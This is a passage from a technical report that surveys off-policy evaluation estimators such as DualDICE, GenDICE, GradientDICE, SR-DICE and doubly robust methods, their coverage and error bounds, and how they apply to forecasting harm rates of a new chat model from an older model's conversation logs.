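At the solution, ζ equals ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)], which is the ratio x. Other convex functions can replace the square. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) uses this general form as a comparison method, with separate neural networks for ν and ζ.

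The DualDICE objective requires the candidate to write new replies to the openings and to the logged prefixes s′, but it doesn't use the old model's probabilities. DualDICE therefore includes the generation step of prefix replay but not the grading.

The variance also remains, because the correct ζ still contains ρ. A neural network may learn a smoother function than the true ratio, which lowers the variance but biases the forecast.

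### Discount factors close to 1

A harm rate counts all replies equally, and real conversations do not end with the same probability after every reply. DualDICE cannot use the natural fix, which is to join the conversations end to end and set γ to 1, because ν₀ at its solution is Eμ[ζ²]/(1 − γ). The mean of ζ² is at least 1, so ν₀ is at least 100 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1. *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* (2023) instead extends the minimax approach to processes that end.

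Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2020) return to the conservation of flow in *GenDICE*. They choose ζ so that each pair's share matches the share that flows into it, and they score the mismatch with a divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. At γ = 1, any multiple of the exact ratio, including zero, also balances the flows. They therefore add the penalty (λ/2) · (Eμ[ζ] − 1)² and prove that any positive λ leaves the exact ratio as the only solution. The same duality step as in DualDICE then gives a minimax problem that they can solve from samples, without knowing the logging probabilities.

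GenDICE requires ζ to be positive, so its network squares its output or applies a similar function. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) point out in *GradientDICE* that this removes the guarantee that training finds the solution. Their counterexample has one state and two possible replies, and both policies choose each reply half the time, so both ratios should be 1. But at one point both ratios are 0 and every gradient is zero, so training that reaches it stops.

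GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared error. It squares the difference between each pair's share and its inflow, then divides by the pair's share of the log. The ratios no longer have to be positive for the solution to be correct, and with linear features the method provably converges. But an imperfect estimate can give some harmful replies a negative weight, which would subtract harm from the forecast. At γ = 1 the proof also requires a penalty on large parameters, which biases the answer. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson show that this bias disappears as the penalty shrinks if the features can represent the true ratio and some further conditions hold. They leave open the case where the features can't represent it.

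The GradientDICE paper reports that its method had a lower final error than GenDICE in 9 of 12 settings on a chain of 13 states. These tests used the learning rate that gave each method the lowest error against the true ratios, which a developer does not have.

### Weights and values in one equation

Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, show that these estimators all come from one linear program. Its unknowns are the candidate's shares of all state-reply pairs, its constraints are the flow equations, and its objective is the average reward. The constraints allow only one solution, so there is nothing to optimise, but every linear program has a dual, and here the unknowns of the dual are the values Q(s,a). Combining the two gives

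L(ζ, Q) = (1 − γ) · E₀[Q(s₀,a₀)] + Eμ[ζ(s,a) · (Y + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))].

A developer can compute a harm rate from this in three ways:

- from the weights and the logged labels, as Eμ[ζ · Y];
- from the values of the candidate's first replies, as (1 − γ) · E₀[Q(s₀,a₀)];
- from both, as L itself.

L becomes the DualDICE objective if we set the labels to zero, write Q as −ν and subtract ½ζ². The other methods differ in which terms they penalise, whether they include the reward, and whether they force the weights to be positive or to average 1. Some penalty is useful because L is linear in ζ and in Q, so gradient methods may fail to converge, but a penalty can also bias the result. Of the eight combinations that Yang and colleagues analysed with exact tables, the weights gave the right answer in six and the values in only one.

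*Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) uses the same symmetry. It either learns weights, using value functions as test functions, or learns value functions, using weights as test functions.

#### The same number from both sides

With linear features for both ζ and Q and no extra constraints, weights and values give the same forecast:

(1 − γ) · φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ b.

Here φ₀ is the average feature vector of the candidate's first replies, and A and b are the matrix and vector that define TD's fixed point, using features of state-reply pairs. A⁻¹b is the TD solution for Q. The row vector (1 − γ) · φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ contains the parameters of ζ, and multiplying it by b brings in the labels. Yang and colleagues note that the result is the same estimate that LSTDQ gives, an older method that solves for TD's fixed point directly.

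Learning a ratio therefore does not protect against the wrong fixed points described earlier. In Kolter's example with 71 percent of the log in the first state, weights learned with the same feature give the same wrong estimate as TD, 3.68 when the true value is 1. But the average of the weights, which should be 1, is about 137. The developer can check that average without knowing the true value, and GenDICE and GradientDICE penalise any departure from 1.

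#### The doubly robust estimator

The third estimate, L, extends the doubly robust idea to sequences of replies. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) derived such an estimator by adding the weight-based and value-based estimates and subtracting a term that contains both errors.

If ζ is exact, conservation of flow makes all the Q terms in L cancel, which leaves Eμ[ζ · Y]. If Q is exact, the bracket averages zero for every pair, which leaves the value-based estimate. Now let both be wrong, with errors e_ζ and e_Q. Subtracting the true harm rate from L leaves

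bias = Eμ[e_ζ(s,a) · (γ · e_Q(s′,a′) − e_Q(s,a))].

Each term is an error in the weights multiplied by an error in the values. In the two-state conversation at γ = 1, suppose the estimated w is 10 percent too low in the risky state and the estimated difference in value between the states is 20 percent too high.

| Estimate | Forecast per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Weights only | 52.9 |
| Values only | 70.6 |
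| Doubly robust | 60.0 |
| Correct answer | 58.8 |

The doubly robust forecast is off by 2 percent, the product of the 10 and 20 percent errors. When both errors are large, so is their product. With w = 1 everywhere and half the correct difference in value, the forecast is 39.0, almost the same as the old model's 38.5, so the developer would miss the increase.

In tests on a grid world and two control tasks, Yang and colleagues got their best estimates from the weights alone. The doubly robust estimates were often better than the value-based ones but generally had higher variance than the weight-based ones, presumably because both the values and the weights they used were wrong. Multiplying the rewards by 10 or 100 kept the value-based estimates from converging in the same number of updates but hardly affected the weight-based estimates.

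### Estimators without a minimax problem

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) splits the problem into two easier ones. Its method, SR-DICE, first learns successor features ψ(s,a), the discounted sum of each feature over the rest of the conversation. If one feature marks angry users, its entry in ψ is the discounted number of replies the candidate will write to an angry user from that point on. Ordinary TD learning with a target network can estimate ψ, with the features in place of the reward.

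The average feature vector over the candidate's replies is then (1 − γ) · ψ₀, where ψ₀ is the average of ψ over its first replies. With ζ = uᵀφ, the expression that DualDICE started from becomes

½ Eμ[(uᵀφ)²] − (1 − γ) · uᵀψ₀,

a least-squares problem whose solution is u = (1 − γ) · C⁻¹ψ₀, with C = Eμ[φφᵀ]. The forecast is

Eμ[uᵀφ · Y] = (1 − γ) · ψ₀ᵀ C⁻¹ Eμ[φY].

But a developer would also get C⁻¹Eμ[φY] by fitting the labels to the features with least squares. Multiplying these fitted weights by (1 − γ) · ψ₀ gives a forecast of the harm rate without estimating a ratio. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this forecast is identical to SR-DICE's and conclude that there is little reason to use SR-DICE for evaluation alone.

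The ratios can still be useful because they do not depend on the labels. A developer who forecasts 20 categories of harm can use one set of ratios for all of them, and can reuse it if the grader changes. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with 1,000 randomly generated reward functions. SR-DICE had the lowest error of the ratio methods on more than 80 percent of them.

AVG-DICE, by Che and colleagues, does without TD learning. For the state at step t of a logged conversation, it computes the product

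γᵗ · ρ₀ · ρ₁ · … · ρₜ₋₁

and fits a regression that predicts this number from the state. Multiplying the prediction by 1 − γ and by the average conversation length gives w(s). With linear features the method converges to the same solution as a regression on the true ratio with the same penalties.

However, AVG-DICE needs whole conversations and the logging probability of every earlier reply. Its regression targets are the same products that Liu and colleagues set out to avoid, and they vary as much as emphatic TD's trace. If every state had its own entry in a table, the weighted average of any function of the state would equal the ordinary importance-sampling estimate. Any reduction in variance must therefore come from the regression, which averages over states with similar features. Che and colleagues report that the best settings change with the discount factor. They chose theirs by comparing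 forecasts with the target policy's true results, which a developer cannot do before release.

Two recent papers extend this work in ways that matter less for a single forecast. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) computes the ratio as a product of two learned representations, one of the starting point and one of the logged pair, without further training for each new policy. This works for policies that the representation already covers, which would not include a newly trained language model. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a simplified update for learning policies produces only the correction for actions, not the one for states. The paper therefore estimates w(s) in a separate step before evaluating costs.

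### Which of these are TD methods

None of these estimators is simply TD(0) with a weight, as COP-TD is, but most contain a temporal difference somewhere.

| Estimator | Old model's probabilities | New replies from the candidate | Relation to TD learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | Needed | Not needed | Uses COP-TD's backward error, but averages it against test functions |
| DualDICE | Not needed | Needed | ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′) is a TD error with the reward set to zero and the sign reversed |
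| GenDICE | Not needed | Needed | Solves the backward recursion by matching distributions, without TD updates |
| GradientDICE | Not needed | Needed | Gradient TD applied to the backward recursion, with the matrix A transposed |
| SR-DICE | Not needed | Needed | Learns its successor features by ordinary off-policy TD |
| AVG-DICE | Needed for all earlier replies | Not needed | None; it is a regression on complete products |

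SR-DICE can therefore inherit TD's instability on another policy's data, since its first stage has no correction for the log's state shares.

### Logs from several earlier models

A developer may want to combine logs from several earlier models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* that a pooled log can be treated as if a single policy had written it. In each state, that policy is an average of the earlier models, weighted by the number of logged replies each gave there. For example, suppose two models each wrote half the log, and the risky state accounts for 2 percent of the first model's replies and 6 percent of the second's. The second model then gets three times the first's weight in that state. If their probabilities of a harmful reply there are 1 and 3 percent, the pooled policy's is 2.5 percent.

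The minimax loss works as before, with this pooled policy in the denominator of ρ. Chen and colleagues estimate the pooled policy from the log, so they do not need to know which model wrote which reply. They also prove that, in large samples and under mild conditions, the estimated probabilities give a ratio at least as accurate as the exact probabilities would. If one kind of reply is overrepresented in the log by chance, its estimated probability is also too high, which lowers its weight and cancels part of the error.

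Pooling the logs also gives lower variance than estimating from each log separately and combining the results. The best way to combine them using state-dependent weights is equivalent to pooling.

These results are less helpful for free text, because estimating the pooled policy would require fitting a new language model to the log, and that model's errors would enter the ratio at every token. DualDICE and its successors avoid this step because they never use the logging policy. All of these methods also assume that users respond the same way throughout the pooled log, which is less plausible when the log covers several product versions.

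### The efficiency bound

Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the error of any estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) derive efficiency bounds to work out which assumptions avoid this exponential growth. These bounds are lower limits on the variance of a well-behaved estimator in large samples.

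The first assumption is that the process is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the rules can still change from step to step, evaluation over long horizons is feasible only when the two policies are similar. The second assumption is that the rules are the same at every step. Under both assumptions, evaluation is feasible even for quite different policies, and even from a single long sequence of dependent steps. Kallus and Uehara also construct an estimator that uses this structure, again by combining weights and values.

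The doubly robust formula shows what limits the precision. With exact ζ and Q, known openings and n independent transitions, its variance is

Eμ[ζ² · (Y + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²] / n,

where V(s′) is the average of Q over the candidate's replies in s′. If a fixed grader always gives the same reply the same label, the only uncertainty left in the bracket is what the user types next. But ζ² multiplies that uncertainty, so a few pairs with very large ratios can still dominate the variance.

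In practice ζ and Q are estimates, and the bias depends on the product of their errors. If both errors shrink faster than n to the power −1/4, the bias shrinks faster than the standard error. With a million transitions, that rate corresponds to errors of roughly 3 percent each, on a suitable scale, and a bias of about 0.1 percent.

The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) adds that the stationary ratio does not grow with the number of steps if the influence of the process's starting point decays at a geometric rate. The two-state conversation meets this condition.

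The two assumptions are hard to reconcile in real conversations. A short summary of the state, such as "risky", can recur at any turn, but users may react differently at their eighth message than at their second, even when the summary is the same. Including the whole history in the state makes the process Markov. But a history of eight messages can only occur at the eighth turn, so earlier turns provide no data about it, and having the same rules at every step no longer helps.

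## How accurate the estimates can be: coverage, model error and benchmark results

The efficiency bound applies when the developer already has good estimates of the ratio ζ and the values Q. Getting those estimates from a log depends on the log's coverage and on whether the fitted functions can represent the true ζ and Q. Every accuracy guarantee for these methods relies on assumptions about both.

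Researchers summarise coverage in a single number, a coverage coefficient. The strictest common one, called concentrability, is the largest ζ(s,a) of any state and reply. In the two-state conversation it is 4.3, for safe replies that keep the conversation risky. A less strict coefficient is the mean of ζ² over the log, which is 1.25 in the same example, so the log's effective sample size is 80 percent of its actual size. A single reply with a ratio of a million raises concentrability to a million, but if the candidate gives that reply once in a billion times, it adds only 0.001 to the mean of ζ².

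With linear features, the coverage requirement can be even weaker. It may be enough for the candidate's average feature vector to be a combination of feature vectors that are common in the log. For example, if the features record only the topic and the user's mood, a log can cover a candidate even if it never repeats a logged sentence.

The requirements on the fitted functions also vary in strength. Realisability means that the true Q is among the functions the developer can fit. Fitted Q evaluation usually needs Bellman completeness, which is much stronger. Ratio methods can do without completeness if a second set of functions contains the true ratio. However, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this set may have to be prohibitively large without prior knowledge of the process.

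### An error bound and its factors

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a bound for LSTDQ, the method that solves for TD's fixed point directly. They assume that Q is exactly linear in the features, that A is invertible and that the log consists of n independent transitions. For large enough n, the error in the forecast of total discounted harm per conversation is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

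V_max/(1 − γ) · √(κ · ln(1/δ) / n),

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/√n.

- V_max is the largest total that any conversation could reach, which is 1/(1 − γ) for harm labels of 0 and 1.
- The other factor of 1/(1 − γ) disappears when we multiply by 1 − γ to get a harm rate per reply.
- κ is the coverage coefficient, (1 − γ)² · φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ C A⁻ᵀ φ₀, where C is the average of φφᵀ over the log and φ₀ the average feature vector of the candidate's first replies.

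κ equals the mean squared weight that a linear ratio method would give the logged replies. If every pair of state and reply has its own feature, κ is the mean of ζ².

The bound is very loose for rare harms. With κ at 1.25, γ at 0.875, 200,000 logged replies and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of about 3,500 per 100,000 replies, not counting the unknown constant. A developer would need almost four billion logged replies to bring that down to 25 per 100,000. The bound is loose mostly because of V_max, which allows for conversations in which every reply is harmful. Amortila and colleagues note that the variance of the values could replace V_max, and this variance is far smaller when harm is rare.

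κ is the more useful part of the bound because it can be enormous even when the distribution ratio is close to 1. Kolter's two-state example shows this if we correct its feature to be 1 in the first state and 1.05 in the second, which makes it exactly proportional to the true values. With unlimited data, LSTDQ then gives the right answer whenever A is not zero. The table applies the formula for κ to conversations that begin in the first state.

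| Share of the log in the first state | Mean squared distribution ratio | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 1.18 | 170 |
| 71% | 1.20 | 1,500 |
| 71.5% | 1.22 | 19 million |
| 80% | 1.54 | 5.3 |

At 71 percent, the log covers both states well, but the developer needs about 1,500 times as much data as when κ is 1. This happens because LSTDQ in effect replaces the real conversation with a simplified one, in which the next features are the best linear prediction from the current ones, and κ measures coverage of that simplified conversation. Near 71.5 percent, the predicted feature's growth at each step almost exactly cancels the discounting, so the total over a conversation becomes huge.

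A developer can estimate κ before anyone has graded a reply, because its formula contains no harm labels. Amortila and colleagues prove a version of the bound that uses this estimate, though it has an extra term for the number of features.

### When the features cannot represent the values

Real features will not represent Q exactly. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, asked how much of the resulting error is unavoidable even with unlimited data. They measure this by the approximation factor, which is the learner's error divided by the smallest error the features allow. If error means the largest error in any state, the best factors any method can guarantee are as follows.

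| What the log contains | Best possible factor |
|---|---|
| Every state, and the learner can tell them all apart | 1 |
| Every state, but the learner sees only its features | 2/(1 − γ) |
| Only some of the states | About 1 + (1 + γ)/σ |

Here σ is the smallest singular value of A, which is zero when A is not invertible. The last factor is correct up to a constant, and only when the discount factor is not too small.

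For a developer who reduces each prefix to a list of features, the middle row is the best case, and its factor is 16 at γ = 0.875. Suppose the harm rate is 50 per 100,000 replies and conversations average eight replies, so the average conversation contains 0.004 harmful replies. Even if the features can represent every state's value to within 0.001, the fitted values may still be wrong by 0.016, which is four times the average the developer wants to estimate. The actual forecast may be more accurate, since it averages over opening messages and some errors may cancel. The factors limit the error of the whole value function, which is harder to estimate than that average.

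LSTD, the version of LSTDQ for state values, achieves the factor in the last row up to a constant, so a better algorithm would not help much there. The middle row requires a different method, which treats each distinct feature vector as a state and solves the resulting model. On Kolter's original example, this method has a factor of 1, while the LSTD solution can be arbitrarily far off. But the amount of data it needs grows with the number of distinct feature vectors, and detailed features of a conversation would produce a new vector for almost every prefix.

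If error instead means the average error over logged states, the factor also depends on how often those states lead to states that are rare in the log. The factor can be infinite if they lead to states that are not in the log.

### Logs that cannot support an estimate

For some logs, no method can estimate harm accurately, even when the values are realisable and coverage appears good. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives the simplest case. In terms of harm, a conversation starts in state A, where replies are harmless, then moves to state B and stays there. Each reply in B is harmful with probability r. The log contains only the step from A to B. The single feature is γ in A and 1 in B, so the true values are exactly proportional to it.

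The TD error on that step is 0 + γ · θ − θ · γ, which is zero for every θ, so TD learning never moves from its starting estimate. The log is compatible with any r, so at γ = 0.875 the harm still to come from A could be anything between 0 and 7 replies. A standard regression check would not reveal the problem, because it measures the average squared feature in the log, which is 0.77 out of a possible 1.

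That example simplifies a result from *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) for conversations of fixed length H. The result assumes that the values of every policy are linear in d features and that the log covers all feature directions equally, which is the best feature coverage possible. These conditions would be ample for ordinary regression, but the number of samples needed to estimate a policy's value can still grow as (d/2)^H.

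In their construction, each step has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state that never appears in the log. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors (under one of two possible replies) divided by √m, so linearity makes its value √m times theirs. That reply leads from an ordinary state to the next step's special state, so the two have the same value, and values grow by a factor of √m with each step back through the conversation. The log contains informative rewards only at the last step, where they are +1 or −1 with a tiny bias. With 20 features and eight steps, the only difference in the log between a policy with value 1 and a policy with value 0 is that +1 comes up 50.005 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 100 million samples.

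Foster and colleagues rule out missing states as the explanation for both results by also requiring concentrability, with a limit of 16. They describe two possible worlds, again given here in terms of harm. The candidate's first reply leads to one of very many middle prefixes. From there, the conversation moves to ending X, where every reply is harmful, or to ending Y, where none is. The log also contains middle prefixes that the candidate never reaches, and these can lead to a third ending, Z. The log includes conversations that reach Z, but none of the replies given there.

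| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle prefixes that the candidate can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable prefix leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable prefix leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged steps from middle prefixes to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Candidate's conversations that end in X | 25% | 50% |

The candidate is twice as harmful in the second world, but the overall frequencies in the log are identical. The value function does not help distinguish reachable prefixes from unreachable ones, because the harm in Z is set so that both kinds have the same value. Even a developer who knows that the true value function is one of two possibilities cannot tell which. The only evidence comes from prefixes that appear more than once, which are rare if there are enough possible prefixes. With 10³⁰ possible prefixes and 500 million logged steps,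 the proof implies that no method can pick the right world more than 75 percent of the time.

This log consists of separate steps. Complete conversations would reveal the answer, because none could pass through an unreachable prefix. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete sequences help in general, and Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that they do not in the worst case. Their examples have two actions, two candidate value functions and complete sequences from a single logging policy. Concentrability grows only as H³, but the required number of sequences grows exponentially in H.

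Their explanation resembles the one for κ. If no function in the developer's set distinguishes two states, and each state appears only once, the developer can do no better than merge them. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on coverage in the merged process, which can be exponentially worse than in the real one. In one of their examples, the target policy soon leaves a group of merged states, but the merged process predicts that it mostly stays. The share of logged data in the group halves at every step, so the ratio for the group becomes huge even though the target policy is no longer there.

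### Whether chat logs resemble the worst cases

These results are arguably all worst cases, constructed to be hard, and estimation may be easier with the features and conversations found in practice. Several details of the proofs support this.

Conversations are short if each reply counts as one step. For data that policies could have produced, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound whose exponential term in the discount factor is 2^(1/(1−γ)). At γ = 0.875 this term is 256, which is no obstacle for a log of 200,000 replies. Jia and colleagues extend the argument from separate steps to whole sequences by inserting extra steps at which the process often jumps to a state drawn at random from the log's distribution, which breaks the link between the earlier and later parts of a sequence. Chats have no such jumps, because users' later messages follow from what came before.

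Short conversations are only a partial defence. Wang and colleagues' bound also grows with the number of features, and is about 39 trillion with 100 features and eight steps. The two worlds in the table need only three steps. They do need random transitions, since Foster and colleagues point out that an existing algorithm succeeds under realisability and concentrability when every action has only one possible outcome. That is true of adding a token to a reply, but the user's next message can vary.

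The most favourable case is a candidate that closely resembles its predecessor. Wang and colleagues show that least-squares evaluation works if the features in the log cover the features that occur after one more reply from the target policy. Let c be the largest factor by which that reply can increase the average squared size of any combination of features. The bound on the squared error contains the product of c over all steps. Over eight replies, this product is 2.1 if c is 1.1 at each step and 256 if c is 2. If each token is a step, even a factor of 1.01 makes the bound useless, just as it made the weights for whole conversations useless.

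The linear theory also gives conditions that are easier to meet than similarity of the whole distributions. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) determines exactly when classical linear methods can identify a policy's value. Amortila and colleagues' 2026 paper adds that κ is at most 1 if the features include a constant, the simplified process does not grow faster than discounting shrinks it, and the average feature vector is the same for the logged replies, the candidate's replies to the next prefixes, and its replies to opening messages. A chat log would rarely meet the last condition, because features such as the number of messages so far, or whether the user has repeated a request, differ on average between openings and later turns.

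The developer can therefore use the log to check whether the features are favorable. A large κ is a clear warning, but a small κ is weaker evidence because it limits the error only if the features can represent the values. The two worlds in the table show that a log may not contain enough information to decide even between two value functions. Wang and colleagues also point out that error amplification had already occurred in earlier experiments, so it is not only a product of their construction.

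### Results on control tasks

Researchers usually test these estimators on games and simulated robots, where they can run the target policy afterwards and compare its results with the estimate. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was the first detailed comparison of a broad range of methods. Earlier papers had tested their methods under such different conditions that practitioners had difficulty choosing a method.

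A later benchmark, DOPE, includes fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling, a doubly robust estimator, a DICE method, a learned model of the environment and the variational power method. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DOPE saves policy snapshots at exponentially increasing intervals during training and uses training algorithms chosen so that the policies differ from those that produced the data. It scores how well a method selects policies separately from how accurately it estimates their values. One score, regret@k, is the gap in value between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates.

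An estimator can meet one of these goals and miss another. Suppose three candidates have true harm rates of 40, 60 and 90 per 100,000, and an estimator puts them at 10, 15 and 20. It ranks them perfectly and has no regret, but a developer with a release limit of 30 would approve all three. The survey notes that deployment may still require an absolute measure of a policy's quality, to assess the cost and danger. Landesberg and Narayan's test on chat prompts found the opposite problem. Adjusted weights gave small errors but ranked the systems no better than guessing.

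Ratio methods have a mixed record on accuracy. They did best in experiments by Yang and colleagues, but Che and colleagues wrote in a 2025 review that ratio estimators struggle to outperform simpler baselines. SR-DICE had lower errors than the other ratio estimators but still did worse than deep off-policy TD, a close relative of fitted Q evaluation that does not correct for how often each state appears in the log.

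The method with the weakest guarantees did best, which gives the defenders some support. That support is limited because a simulated robot's state is a short list of positions and speeds, which a log can cover far more densely than it can cover conversations.

Che and colleagues tested their estimator, AVG-DICE, on simulated robots. It was at least as accurate as the leading ratio estimators, and sometimes orders of magnitude more accurate. Its estimates also stabilized fastest. Che and colleagues tuned AVG-DICE for these tasks but ran the competing methods with the settings from their original papers, so some of the advantage may come from the tuning.

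## What becomes of the correction when the state is a whole conversation

After the opening message, almost no two conversations contain the same text, so a state that includes the whole conversation almost never recurs. The distribution ratio w(s) then has a simple form and loses its main advantage over ordinary importance weighting.

### Tokens within a reply, turns within a conversation

A developer can apply the theory at two scales. The first is within a reply, where each token is an action and the state is the prefix plus the tokens written so far. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) models generation this way, as a Markov chain over partial texts. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the only uncertainty is which token the model will pick, and the developer can get those probabilities from the model. The developer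 therefore learns nothing more about these transitions from the log.

The transition between replies is the user's next message, u, whose distribution p(u|s,a) is unknown. The log contains one sample from this distribution for each logged reply, and every sample is a response to what the old model wrote.

Token-level TD learning therefore estimates something the developer can find more directly by letting the candidate model finish the reply. The correction can only be useful at the level of turns.

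### Conversations that end

A stationary distribution requires a process that never stops. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) construct such a process for dialogue as part of their method, ENIGMA. They pad every conversation to the same length, T_max, with numbered dummy states in which nothing happens, and then start a new conversation from the usual distribution of openings. They prove that this process has a unique stationary distribution and that its average reward is the expected reward per conversation divided by T_max.

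When the reward is the harm label, the result is the expected number of harmful replies per conversation. To get the rate per reply, a developer can apply the same weights to a second reward, which is 1 for every real reply and 0 for every dummy state, and divide the first result by the second, which cancels T_max.

The alternative is to give each turn its own distribution. Let wₜ(s) be the probability that a conversation with the candidate is in state s at turn t, divided by the same probability for the old model. If users open conversations in the same way with both models, w₁ is 1 everywhere, and the backward recursion gives each later turn from the one before:

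wₜ₊₁(s′) = Eμ[ρ · wₜ(s) | the state at turn t + 1 is s′].

This needs no discount factor and no normalisation, and for conversations of eight replies it stops after seven steps. The harm rate is

Σₜ Eμ[wₜ · ρₜ · Yₜ] / Σₜ Eμ[wₜ],

where ρₜ is the importance ratio of the whole reply at turn t, Yₜ is its harm label, and turns that a logged conversation does not reach count as zero. The numerator is the candidate's expected number of harmful replies per conversation and the denominator its expected number of replies.

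### The full-history identity

Suppose that the state is the full history. At turn t it consists of the opening message x, the earlier replies a₁ to aₜ₋₁ and the user's reactions u₁ to uₜ₋₁. A conversation can reach this state in only one way, by containing exactly these messages in this order. With the candidate, the probability of that is

p(x) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(u₁|s₁,a₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁) · p(uₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁).

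For the old model, μ replaces π and everything else stays the same. Dividing one by the other cancels the opening message and all the user's reactions, which leaves

wₜ(sₜ) = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₜ₋₁.

The distribution ratio of a full history is the product of the earlier importance ratios. The backward recursion gives the same result, because each history can be reached in only one way and the average over arrivals therefore has one term. Restarts do not help either, because the formula Jiang and colleagues derive for the stationary share of a reply contains the same factors, divided by T_max.

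So the weight w₈ · ρ₈ that a developer applies to the label of the eighth reply is the product of all eight ratios. This is ordinary importance sampling for sequences, with the mean squared weight of about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculated earlier for eight 500-token replies. A corrected TD update at the eighth reply is multiplied by the same factor. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the minimax loss, avoided such products by weighting single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Here the two weightings are the same, because each state already contains the whole trajectory up to that point.

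The identity also holds within a reply. The state before the last token contains every earlier token, so the state's ratio is the product of those tokens' ratios.

### Merging histories into a summary

Variance falls only if the analyst treats different histories as the same state. Let φ be a summary of the history, such as "the user wants a harsher version", and write W for the product of the earlier ratios. The candidate's share of a summary is the sum of its shares of all the histories with that summary, and each of those is W times the old model's share. Dividing by the old model's share of the summary gives

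w(φ) = Eμ[W | φ].

The weight of a summary is the average of W over the logged histories that share it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) studies estimators of this form, which replace the full weight with its average given some part of the history. If that part is everything up to the current reply, the estimator averages only the later ratios and is the one just described.

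Before the eighth reply, W has a mean square of about 10¹⁵, but if the histories fall into groups whose average weights never exceed 3, the mean square of w(φ) is at most 3.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* also gives examples in which averaging the weights does not reduce the variance of the estimate. This can happen because the estimate sums weighted rewards from several steps, and averaging can remove negative correlations between those weighted rewards. The problem should matter little for rare harms. If no conversation contains more than one harmful reply, each contributes at most one weighted label, and averaging should not increase the variance because the square of an average weight is never larger than the average of the squared weights.

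However, the developer has to estimate w(φ), and averaging the logged values of W would leave most of their noise in the result. The recursion from one summary to the next avoids the product because each step uses only the ratio for the latest reply. That ratio still has a mean square of 145, so the developer would also want to group replies into kinds, such as "refuses" or "complies mildly". The ratio for a kind is its share of the candidate's replies divided by its share of the old model's. The developer can estimate both shares without token probabilities by generating new candidate replies to the logged prefixes and counting how many of each model's replies are of that kind. The recursion is then valid if the summary and the kind of reply contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

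### The bias from what a summary omits

In an invented example, a model has drafted the message to the former colleague, and the user now wants a harsher version. Users make this request equally often whether the first draft was plain or already mentioned the divorce. The summary records only the request.

| First draft | Old model | Candidate | W | Candidate's chance of a harmful next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
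| Plain | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 1% |
| Mentions the divorce | 10% | 50% | 5 | 11% |

The average of W is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, so the summary gets a weight of 1. The forecast is the candidate's harm rate over the old model's mix of histories, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%, but the true rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%. The weight of 1 is correct for the summary, and the effective sample size would be 100 percent, so the usual diagnostics would not detect the error.

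In general, at any one turn,

forecast − truth = −Eμ[Cov(W, hπ | φ)],

where the covariance is taken over the logged histories that share a summary. In the example, the covariance is 4 percentage points. Merging causes no error if, within each group, all the histories are equally dangerous or all have the same W, or if danger and W are unrelated. The forecast is too low when the candidate's earlier replies favour the histories in which it goes on to cause harm, and this is the very effect that the state correction was supposed to capture.

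An omission can also distort later turns. Suppose both histories carry the same risk now, and both models respond to the request for a harsher version in the same way. After a plain first draft, 5 percent of users go on to ask for help posting the message publicly, compared with 40 percent after a draft that mentions the divorce. Users then make that request in 8.5 percent of these conversations with the old model and 22.5 percent with the candidate. The correct ratio for the new state is 2.65, but the recursion passes on the weight of 1.

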